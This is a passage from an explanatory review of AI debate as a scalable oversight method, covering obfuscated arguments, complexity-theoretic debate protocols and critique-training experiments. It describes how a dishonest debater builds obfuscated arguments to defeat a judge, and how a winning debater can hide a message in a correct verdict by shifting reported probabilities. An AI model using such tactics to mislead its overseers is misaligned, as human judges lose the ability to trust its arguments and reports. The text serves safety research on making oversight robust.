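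Claims about probabilities needed a different scoring system. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%, a judge who picks whichever forecast was closer to the outcome will prefer the liar 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. On a logarithmic scale, the liar gains about 0.02 points in 98% of cases and loses about 5.3 in the rest, for an average loss of about 0.09. They also had players state probabilities conditionally. An honest player might know that claims A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. The player can express this by saying "50% for A, and 0% for B if A is true", whereas "50% each" would leave it out.

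### The strategy they could not repair

That last case resembles the trick that no rule change stopped. Barnes and colleagues had already encountered an early form of this trick, which they called the long computation problem. Barnes was playing both sides in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

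A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the judge would then have to compare two whole arguments in a field they don't know, and debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

The prime-counting debate has the same weakness once the players have limited computing power. Suppose both know the true total but can only estimate the count for smaller ranges. Alice overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess over the two halves. Bob knows her total is wrong but can't tell which half to challenge, so he guesses, and each guess roughly halves the excess in the range still under debate. After three guesses, an excess of about one remains in a range of more than a hundred million numbers. By the time the range is small enough to count exactly, Alice's figure is probably right.

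Barnes and Christiano defined an obfuscated argument as one whose conclusion both debaters know to be wrong, and which has three properties:

- A small number of flawed steps makes it invalid.
- It is so large that going through it in any naive way is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

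Obfuscated arguments do harm mainly because true arguments can look like them. An honest debater may also need a long argument that a few errors would ruin, and a dishonest opponent can then claim that it must contain a flaw somewhere. The honest debater can reply that an opponent this capable would have found the flaw. That reply fails if it isn't true, if the honest debater doesn't know whether it's true, or if the only grounds for it are an intuition from having seen many examples, which a judge can't check.

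In both cases, the judge therefore sees a complicated argument that one player says is very probably sound and the other says probably has a flaw somewhere. A judge who accepts any unrefuted argument will accept obfuscated ones, but rejecting arguments over flaws nobody has located lets a liar defeat sound arguments by claiming they have such flaws.

### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two very large primes. Factoring it is extremely hard, but showing that it isn't prime is easy. The question in their debate is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

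The honest debater reports that a primality test identifies RSA-2048 as composite and gives a two-step proof that the test works. The first step is that lemma L is true, and the second is that L implies the test is always right when it calls a number composite. The dishonest debater also argues in two steps, claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The dishonest debater chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is as likely to be below it as above it.

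The honest debater knows that at least one of the liar's steps is false. But if they could always say which one, they could factor the number by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. So the only honest reply is "one of these is wrong, but I don't know which." The liar can say the same about the two steps of the honest proof. If the debate continues into the details, it ends at a small claim that one side calls certain and the other calls very probable. That claim is always correct in the honest proof, and in the liar's argument it is wrong only on the rare occasion when the debate lands on an actual factor.

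Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. If so, the liar's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor shows nothing. The proof is also short enough to read in full. Barnes and Christiano were worried about subjects where no such difference is visible, and they pointed out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

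### How to build an obfuscated argument

The method, which needs no cryptography, starts with the answer you have to defend. You look for a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that assuming it helps your case, and it must sound like something an honest debater would say. You then argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, and you defend both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, either you're defending something true or you hold a collection of false but relevant assumptions from which it's easy to argue for a false answer.

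To state this in formal logic, let F be a false claim and A a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The liar asserts A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. To defend A, the liar takes another statement B, also equally likely to be true or false, and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. A third such statement, C, splits A ⇒ F in the same way. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. An opponent who is certain that F is false still can't tell which it is without knowing whether A, B and C are true. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

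Each debate follows one path through an argument and tests the claim at the end. If an argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps and you check 50 of them at random, you have a 5% chance of finding the flaw. For a 95% chance you would have to check 950 steps, and by then you might as well have the debaters write out the whole argument and check all of it. But if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong, 50 checks would find a flaw in a wrong argument more than 99% of the time. This is why Barnes and Christiano concluded that you can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only when many steps are wrong.

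The judge's own mistakes make this worse. If a judge wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred, checking a random step would reject a true argument about ten times as often as it would find the real flaw in the 1,000-step argument. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions. One argument had about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded, and the largest disagreement at the ends of its branches was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

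### Why the theoretical promise shrank

The 2018 theorem in *AI safety via debate* showed that debate can solve problems up to PSPACE, because a judge can settle a very long computation by following one disputed stretch of it, provided that each intermediate state is short enough to read. Cross-examination removed that condition by letting the honest debater question saved copies of its opponent. A liar is then in effect committed to every detail of states far too long to write down, and the honest debater can ask about the one detail that matters. This raised the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. In principle, debate could then reward the right answer whenever some argument for it had steps a human could follow, however long the argument.

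Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real models to have it, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped models would have clever internal representations of problems that would be exponentially large in human terms, and debate would let them spell out only the parts in dispute. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, only conclusions in the class MA can be trusted.

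MA (Merlin–Arthur) is the class of problems for which a prover, Merlin, can write one proof of polynomial length that a verifier, Arthur, checks in polynomial time using randomness. It's close to NP, which a judge can handle without debate, so in this worst case debate adds little, although it was supposed to let a weak judge handle problems far beyond NP. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large to understand unaided, but only if those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training.

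A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and then quote from each other's text. The reply was that this works and is close to how one would run debates in practice, but it only covers arguments short enough to write down, which again limits debate to the complexity class MA.

This limit matters because experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could support with an argument that a layperson can verify step by step. Physicists, for example, use concepts that simplify a problem, and they trust those concepts because they have worked before. In a debate, they must either justify the concepts or argue without them, and the resulting long argument may be structured so that their expertise no longer helps them notice a mistake.

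### What was new, and how firm it is

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate can be computationally out of reach. Barnes and Christiano's only new claim was that in ordinary-language debates between people, a dishonest debater can often create such a situation in a way that's hard to tell from honest play. This turned a gap in a proof into something a trained model might learn to exploit in general. They reported that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

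The evidence for this is thin. Barnes said on AXRP that her team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone with practice could get good at producing them. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. In mechanics, Barnes could sometimes sense that an argument was fishy, for example because an energy argument would usually be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea. The trick was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater has easier tricks there. The finding is best read as a well-described failure that skilled people met repeatedly. The team did not measure how often it would occur or how well a trained model would produce such arguments.

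Barnes and Christiano thought the natural next step was to let the honest debater argue that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But they expected the debater's reasons to be hard to defend before a judge, because those reasons are often just a feeling that one approach to a problem will get messy and another won't.

### Responses

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, defended debate a few weeks later. He noted that the physics puzzles are designed to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics, so a confusing argument about them shows little about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. He thought a few weeks of practice might be enough for good physicists to refute the dishonest arguments. He also pointed out that the debaters could not make empirical predictions. People argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, he wrote,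 until they began testing predictions as well. Finally, he thought the researchers expected too much in wanting to get at everything a model knows. This is not possible even with a cooperative person, because much human knowledge is tacit. He thought debate would be useful if it reliably reached part of a model's knowledge.

Ngo's point about expertise is fair and still worth testing, though Barnes and colleagues had picked some of their questions because their debaters understood them deeply. Predictions would help where a disputed step can be tested easily, but they help less in the cases that motivated debate, such as a transit plan whose effects take years to appear, unless some intermediate claim can be checked sooner. Ngo's last point raises the question of what safety requires. Barnes and Christiano wanted to learn everything a model knows so that a supervisor could foresee any harmful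 consequence the model foresees. This aim later became its own research problem, called eliciting latent knowledge. Barnes said that access to everything the model knows is clearly sufficient to catch deception, but that it's less clear whether it's necessary.

Christiano responded by looking for a second method to use alongside debate. He and Barnes hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate suits the first. As an example of the second, suppose a debater says that breaking a physics problem down by energy works better than breaking it down by forces, and the only reason is that it has worked better on past problems. The two sides could in principle argue about how the energy approach did on each half of the training data, and keep subdividing, but a model doesn't remember its record on each example, so it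 can't defend the claim.

"Learning the prior", later also "imitative generalisation", tries to make knowledge of this kind checkable. Barnes explained it with pictures of dogs. You have labelled photos of various breeds, and new photos to label, but nobody available knows anything about breeds. If every husky in the labelled photos stands in snow, an ordinary model may learn that snow means husky and fail on a husky standing on grass. Imitative generalisation searches for a written guide to the breeds instead. Call the guide z, the labelled photos x₁ to xₙ and their labels y₁ to yₙ. People, with AI help if z is long, estimate how plausible z is in itself and how well someone following it would predict each label. The search looks for the guide with the highest value of

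log P(z) + log P(y₁ | x₁, z) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ, z).

"Huskies are photos with snow" fits the labelled photos as well as "huskies are fluffy, grey and wolf-like", but people who know roughly what animals are will find it much less plausible, so the description of the dog is chosen. People then use that guide to label the new photos, and a model learns to imitate them. How the model handles unfamiliar cases now depends on human judgment about which rules are reasonable, rather than on whatever pattern the network happened to learn.

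Barnes acknowledged that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work as it stood. The main difficulty is finding a form for the guide that a computer can search as easily as it trains a neural network and that people can still understand. The method also needs debate, because a guide holding most of what a large model knows would be far too long to read, and people would need debates to judge its plausibility. An obfuscated argument could then make a bad guide seem plausible. Even so, the problem changed what its discoverers worked on. They thought the question of trusting what models learn from data was better suited to machine-learning experiments or theory than to more debates between people, and by April 2021 Barnes was no longer working on debate. Irving continued to work on debate and looked for rules that avoid the problem, beginning with the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen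 and colleagues.

In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a question split into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. The person combining the replies gets a wrong answer from a tree that looks like a good one, and can't always tell the difference without expanding the whole tree.

In the 80,000 Hours interview of 2026, Irving extended the claim to every scalable oversight method, including amplification and constitutional AI. In constitutional AI, which was developed at Anthropic, a model criticises and grades answers according to written principles. Irving explained that even a superintelligent model has limits. If it's better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence against it, and the evidence against it should decide the matter, the wrong answer wins by default. Constitutional AI has no debaters, but a grader can still approve a plausible answer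 because it can't find the decisive objection, and training would then reward more answers like it. A human reader would have the same difficulty with long AI-written research that contains a hidden mistake.

Irving said that any of these methods, if used where humans can no longer reliably supervise, would have a fairly good chance of running into the problem, though "not with certainty", and that nobody has a good solution. To show that the problem could occur, one need only assume that the models have limited abilities and that the judge must rely on them. How likely it is depends on how often a model can build a convincing case that an equally capable model can't refute, and the human experiments only suggested that this is possible. Current models are a poor test because their debates break down after a couple of turns. Irving worries that labs will see little of the problem while people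 can still check most of the work, and that it will become serious once people no longer can.

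## Doubly-efficient debate and later debate theory

The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so it gave no guarantee for an honest debater without enough computing power to find a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in a November 2023 paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML the following year. They required that the honest debater be able to win with roughly the computation needed to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

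### Debates that an honest debater can afford

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a black box that answers short questions with yes or no. The judge puts its questions to real people, while the debaters predict people's answers from what they learned in training, so only the judge's questions take human time. A debate is doubly efficient if the debaters' work grows only polynomially with the length of the problem and the judge needs very few human answers, ideally a fixed number.

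The main theorem of doubly-efficient debate for predictable judgements covers any problem that a procedure can settle in T steps, where a step may ask people a question of length l. For any such problem, there is a debate with cross-examination that the honest debater always wins. Up to constant factors, the debaters need time T log T and the judge needs time l log T. The judge asks people only a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The theorem assumes that people always answer the same question the same way and that the debaters know what they would answer.

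Suppose the question is whether a company's legitimate expenses exceeded £50 million last year, and there are a million receipts. Alice says yes. For each receipt, she writes one line with her ruling on whether the expense was legitimate and the running total. Bob challenges line 618,204, a £185 dinner that Alice allowed, which took the total from £31,407,112 to £31,407,297. The judge looks only at that line and the total before it. Bob wins if a person would not call the dinner a business expense. Otherwise Alice wins, because the addition is right.

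If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her lines must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the work once. If every line is right, Bob can't find a real error, however clever he is. A liar can't use an obfuscated argument here, because both debaters can check every line. The log T appears in the bounds because Bob must specify which line is wrong, and identifying one line in a million takes 20 binary digits.

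Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two debaters because the computation being checked includes human judgement, which they treat as a black box since nobody has an exact definition of it. Complexity theorists already knew how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but those methods require an exact definition of the computation, and the main theorems behind them are false once part of it is a black box.

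### When people disagree

Real judges don't all give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for random judgements. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, one debater, Alice, states how likely a person is to call it flawed, say 75%. The debate needs a definite outcome to continue from, so each debater asks a fresh copy of the opponent for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and treat the study as flawed if the result is at most 0.75, so neither side controls the draw. If the other debater, Bob, thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge polls human raters. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

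The guarantee is weaker here. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, which repeated debates can raise. The theorem also requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how far small errors can add up. This means that shifting the probabilities of all the human answers by some small amount shifts the probability of the final answer by less than K times as much. The debaters then need O(K²T log T) time, and the judge asks O(K²) questions.

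K can be large. Suppose a procedure answers yes only if 1,000 separate judgements are all yes. If the probability of a yes on each judgement falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of a final yes falls from 100% to about 37%, so K is above 600 and K² is above 360,000. The judge would need to give more answers than the whole procedure contains. The constants are large too. Even with K equal to 1, the protocol as written has the judge draw about 20 million samples for a single disputed step. These constants come from a proof, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer in the proof language Lean uses different ones, but nobody could run the protocol as it stands with human raters.

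### What the judge saves, and what the protocol gives up

Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge, so a person with unlimited patience could check it alone. The protocol saves that person nearly all of the work, but it still only handles questions whose arguments somebody can write down, which is the limit Barnes and Christiano had reached in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that a very capable system might reach a conclusion through a computation that can't be written in a form a human could follow. They also noted that their protocols are a form of process supervision in which an opponent chooses which step the supervisor looks at.

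In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate a judge has to read, and the number can be very small. Suppose a circuit of AND and OR gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(size) bits, and the values of the gate and its inputs, which take 3 more. For a circuit of a million gates, the total is about 23 bits.

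The same trick works on the judge's own deliberation. Alice writes out, step by step, how the judge would evaluate the debate, and Bob points to an error in her account. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that a judge who reads only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. That class is essentially PSPACE plus a limited hint that depends only on n, and it contains every problem that efficient debate can decide. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least about log n bits, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2^k bits that could ever be read.

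In theory, then, human reading time need not limit debate. But the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address the obfuscated arguments problem. It also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, and a real judge who misreads the one disputed gate gets the whole debate wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026, first version June 2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to bring back the long arguments that the 2023 protocol excludes. Their protocol again lets debaters split claims recursively, so nobody has to write out the whole argument, but the honest critic no longer has to find the flaw.

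Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is, and how likely they are in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, his estimate is compared with the person's judgment.

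In the RSA-2048 debate, the liar, Alice, claims that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. The old rules required the honest debater, Bob, to say which claim was false. He can now give each claim a 50% chance of being true and give no chance to both being true, which is consistent with his knowledge that the number has factors. To benefit, Alice would have to know which claim is true, and she can't factor the number either.

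The same holds if there are ten subclaims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. A similar problem arises in code review when a programmer submits all the logic for a task as one giant function, and a reviewer is sure it has bugs but can't say where. Under these rules, the reviewer can give low odds that each part works, and the programmer has to show that those odds are wrong, for example with good tests.

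An honest Alice in turn needs a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and 66 of 99 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If 17 chosen at random are wrong, each of the 66 has about a 26% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion always changes. That is about 4 times the chance for each study, so ρ is about 4. If each study had at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most about a 4% chance of changing. By contrast, if a proof has 100 necessary steps and one unknown step is false, each step has only a 1% chance of being the false one, but the proof is certainly invalid, so ρ is 100.

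Without stability, Bob could cheat an honest Alice. He could call her correct 100-step proof worthless, give each step a 1% chance of being wrong, and be only slightly wrong about any step she examined. With stability, a large lie about the conclusion requires a sizeable lie about at least one subclaim. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so once a lie surfaces, or the human judge exposes it, Alice recovers everything she lost earlier.

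If the splitting goes d levels deep, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim she uses and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any Bob. For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. That Bob needs a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where q is the number of subclaims per round and each gate may call on Alice's own abilities. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, and this upper bound doesn't require stability. Unstable arguments stop earning reward under these rules, whether or not they are true.

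A serious weakness is how much computation Bob's strategy needs. With ten subclaims per round, 2^(3q) is already more than a billion, and with the 99 drug studies it is far too large to be practical, although large collections of evidence are the natural source of stable arguments. The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct him with a learning procedure that they say nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers, so actual training would have to find him some other way. The reward for honesty is also so small that, with ρ at 4 and ten levels, it takes on the order of a million debates to get a useful training signal.

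Bob must also know whatever Alice knows. One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same or similar models, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

The 2025 preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it with the definition above, which uses each subclaim's overall probability. They became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

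### Barnes's objection and the authors' own limits

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the first version of the paper in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, on the AI Alignment Forum. Barnes replied that the technical work had really impressed her, but she thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed it would change in the next version. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem of obfuscated arguments.

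A judge can avoid being misled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, so Barnes's problem was how to accept the honest ones. She hoped that the problem rarely arises, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because most true claims have a compact, stable argument. She thought her players might have found more stable arguments if they had used more independent lines of evidence. Her other hope was a protocol that can detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to notice a flaw in it. In the RSA debate, the debaters would notice a flaw in the proof about the primality test but not in the claims about factors. Prover-estimator debate can't use this difference, because a long honest proof is as unstable as a long false one.

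Irving agreed with her, and the post had already acknowledged that most questions might not have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, disagreed. He thought the result should significantly change the views of anyone who had not realised that the only danger from obfuscation is that honest arguments get rejected. The theorem does improve on blanket caution, because it lets a judge reward a long argument that rests on plenty of overlapping evidence, and the honest critic needs little more computing power than the prover. That helps with drug trials and legal disputes, but not with a 1,000-step derivation. For those, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters write mathematical subclaims as proofs that a computer can check, and debating only the fuzzier ones. This would work if the relevant questions divide neatly into the two kinds, which they call an optimistic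 hope.

### How far sensitivity limits debate

Li and Xun then worked with Chen and Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same stable problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each with yes or no. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random to examine next, so he doesn't need to know which one is false.

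If Alice says that 66 of the 99 drug studies are favourable when most are not, a study Bob picks at random from the 66 will be misreported at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 are favourable, a single error would overturn the result, and Bob could only be sure by checking all 50. Under the rules, he can reject that argument as too sensitive. For other ways of combining evidence, Bob solves a small optimisation problem to decide how often to pick each subclaim. The quantity it minimises, called fractional block sensitivity in complexity theory, equals ρ.

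Li and colleagues proved that an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, while a wrong Alice loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ρ at 4 and three levels of 99 subclaims, about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a wrong Alice, even though the full argument has 970,299 endpoints. Their guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees correctness only on average. In their game, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways, so its designers recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect their own game to be easier to train, but they haven't tried it.

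They also proved that this is the best possible result under the usual assumptions. If every split in an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must consult on the order of ρ^d human judgements to tell a true argument from a false one, including those that Bob only predicts. This quantifies Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that a trustworthy argument must be either small or robust. It also means that better rules of this kind won't solve the problem for long honest arguments that depend on every step.

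Two options remain. A protocol might exploit the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, or it might drop the assumption that human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues find it implausible that the classical methods, which need access to a computation's inner workings, could apply to human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi took a related approach in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single prover. According to Li and colleagues, this method works if the conclusion holds despite errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers have a simple algebraic structure. The drug example fits the first condition, because a random check catches the liar and no skill is needed to choose it. Debate theory may therefore have made the most progress on the questions where an opponent is least necessary.

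### A correct verdict can carry a hidden message

All these theorems concern whether the judge reaches the right answer. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) asked what else a winning debater can do. For example, a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance, even though nobody asked about that.

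Holland and colleagues analyzed this mathematically using the 2023 protocol for random judgements. Alice holds a hidden bit and shifts each probability she reports slightly up or down depending on the bit's value. The protocol tolerates errors of up to 1/(4d) in these reports, where d is 150K. They proved that if she keeps each shift below 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.5 percentage points of what it would be without the shifts. The information she leaks grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T the number of steps, until the bit is fully revealed. With K equal to 1, the shift is at most 1/2400, so leaking one bit this way would take millions of steps, but the protocol is designed for very long computations.

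As a partial remedy, Bob can challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as the error at a single step. An honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice whose shift is at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150. With a window of 256 steps, Bob can catch a shift of 1/(16d). Catching a shift a tenth that size takes a window 100 times as long, which means more work for the judge.

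The title slightly overstates the theorem, because this Alice isn't strictly honest. She knowingly reports numbers that are slightly off, though within the permitted error. A separate example in the paper fits the title better. In it, a program picks among several correct answers, and its choice reveals a hidden fact. Holland and colleagues trained no models, so they leave open whether a real debater would learn either strategy. The result does identify a gap in all the earlier guarantees, since a judge who is right every time may still end up with beliefs the debater chose to plant.

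### Where the theory has gone

A number of complexity theorists now work on debate, with public funding. In 2025 Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000, and the UK's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, includes complexity theory among its areas. Holland and colleagues worked with Australia's AI safety institute. Irving has since moved to Resolution (formerly Sequent), which the corrected prover-estimator paper lists as his affiliation. Debate is directly linked to this work, partly because so many of the same people are involved. Brown-Cohen, for example, is an author of four of the six theory papers above.

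Results about debate have also started to feed back into complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that if a debate judge had to read at least log n + 6 bits to decide some problem in NP, that problem would need circuits with at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is roughly 5n.

Debate's connection to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested players, is looser. In 2026 Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris applied it to making AI agents honest and obedient when nobody knows their preferences or abilities. Holland and colleagues cite that work as a possible remedy for the hidden-message problem. Economists have studied such incentives for decades independently of debate, so the overlap more likely reflects a shared interest than debate's influence.

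A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched one that uses theorems and experimental evidence about debate. It argues that a system trained to succeed at debate will be honest, given further assumptions about training and deployment. The theorems support only the step from winning to answering correctly, and only for players who have found their best strategies. They don't show that training will find those strategies, or that the human answers on which a debate ultimately rests are sound. Irving said that a systematic bias in the judges could break the scheme before the debate rules mattered. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the sketch still "has a lot more holes to fill".

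As far as public documents show, none of this has changed how anyone trains a deployed model. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving called designing a working training setup the biggest empirical question, and thought the protocol as written was perhaps too restrictive for training. They recommended that one model propose and defend a solution while the other looks for flaws, and that the debaters state explicit probabilities. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model solves and another criticises, but the judge scores whole solutions and nobody estimates the probabilities of subclaims. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model from DeepSeek, as an example of "debate-like" training at scale, because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, but they offer no evidence that DeepSeek took the idea from debate.

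Irving blames part of the gap on the experiments. He thinks most studies of scalable oversight since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so few people have worked on the details. Barnes would rather see small studies in which well-trained human judges engage deeply, and she would check whether they get the right answer almost every time. She argued that studies looking for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need so many examples that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

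## Critique training and sandwiching experiments

The slow, careful studies that Barnes wants are expensive, and researchers at OpenAI turned to a much simpler method. One model answers a question, a second points out flaws in the answer, and a person judges without any further exchange between the models.

### A debate that stops at the first objection

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei placed this exchange between direct human judgment and full debate. People can judge the answers to some tasks by themselves. If the flaws in an answer are too subtle for people to notice, a system that points out flaws can help. But an alleged flaw may itself be hard to judge, and may have flaws of its own, so debate allows further replies.

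If a debate stops after a critique, the critic has no opponent to refute a false claim. In the holiday debate, Alice's objection about the passport would rule out Bali if Bob couldn't reply that there is an expedited service. Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would tell the truth at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. That hope depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell, and on an opponent being there to refute them. A critic with the last word who is rewarded for convincing the judge earns as much for an invented flaw as for a real one whenever the judge can't tell them apart. The argument for honesty at equilibrium therefore applies only where the judge can check every critique unaided.

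### Helping people find flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The same model learned to write and criticise summaries, so as a critic it could probably detect any mistake it could detect as a writer. It learned both tasks by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning.

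In the main experiment, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary, and some of them also saw eight critiques from the model. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. When the model had written the summaries, people working alone found flaws in 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. People who saw critiques found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

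Finding more flaws doesn't prove better judgement, because people may accept bad critiques. So Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The summary writers judged 73% of the unassisted readers' critiques valid and 71% of the assisted readers', so the help did not make readers noticeably more gullible. But even with help, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that takes a person about ten minutes at most and doesn't really require assistance.

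Saunders and colleagues named three 2018 proposals, iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, as earlier versions of their basic idea, which is to have AI help people evaluate AI. Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed, trains assistants on tasks that people can judge, uses them to help people judge harder tasks, and repeats the process. Leike also co-authored the critique work, and William Saunders had worked on Ought's argument experiment and on Barnes and Christiano's report about obfuscated arguments.

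The same team tested whether a two-step debate would give a good training signal. They gave their largest model pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and had it pick the honest one using two methods. In the first, it estimated directly whether each summary was flawed. In the second, a stand-in for debate, it wrote several critiques of each summary and estimated how helpful a person would find the best one. The second method improved with more critiques but seemed to level off below the first. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a naive two-step debate would work less well on this task than training on people's direct judgements. They suspected that their helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over serious flaws, and thought debate might do better where people make systematic mistakes.

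### Flaws a model recognises but does not explain

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model generates answers, recognises bad ones, and explains what is wrong with them. To put all three on one scale, they had the model write two summaries of the same text and tried different ways of choosing between them:

- To measure generation, they took a summary without choosing.
- To measure recognition, they kept the summary that the model considered less likely to be flawed.
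- To measure explanation, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how serious it was, and they kept the summary with the milder one.

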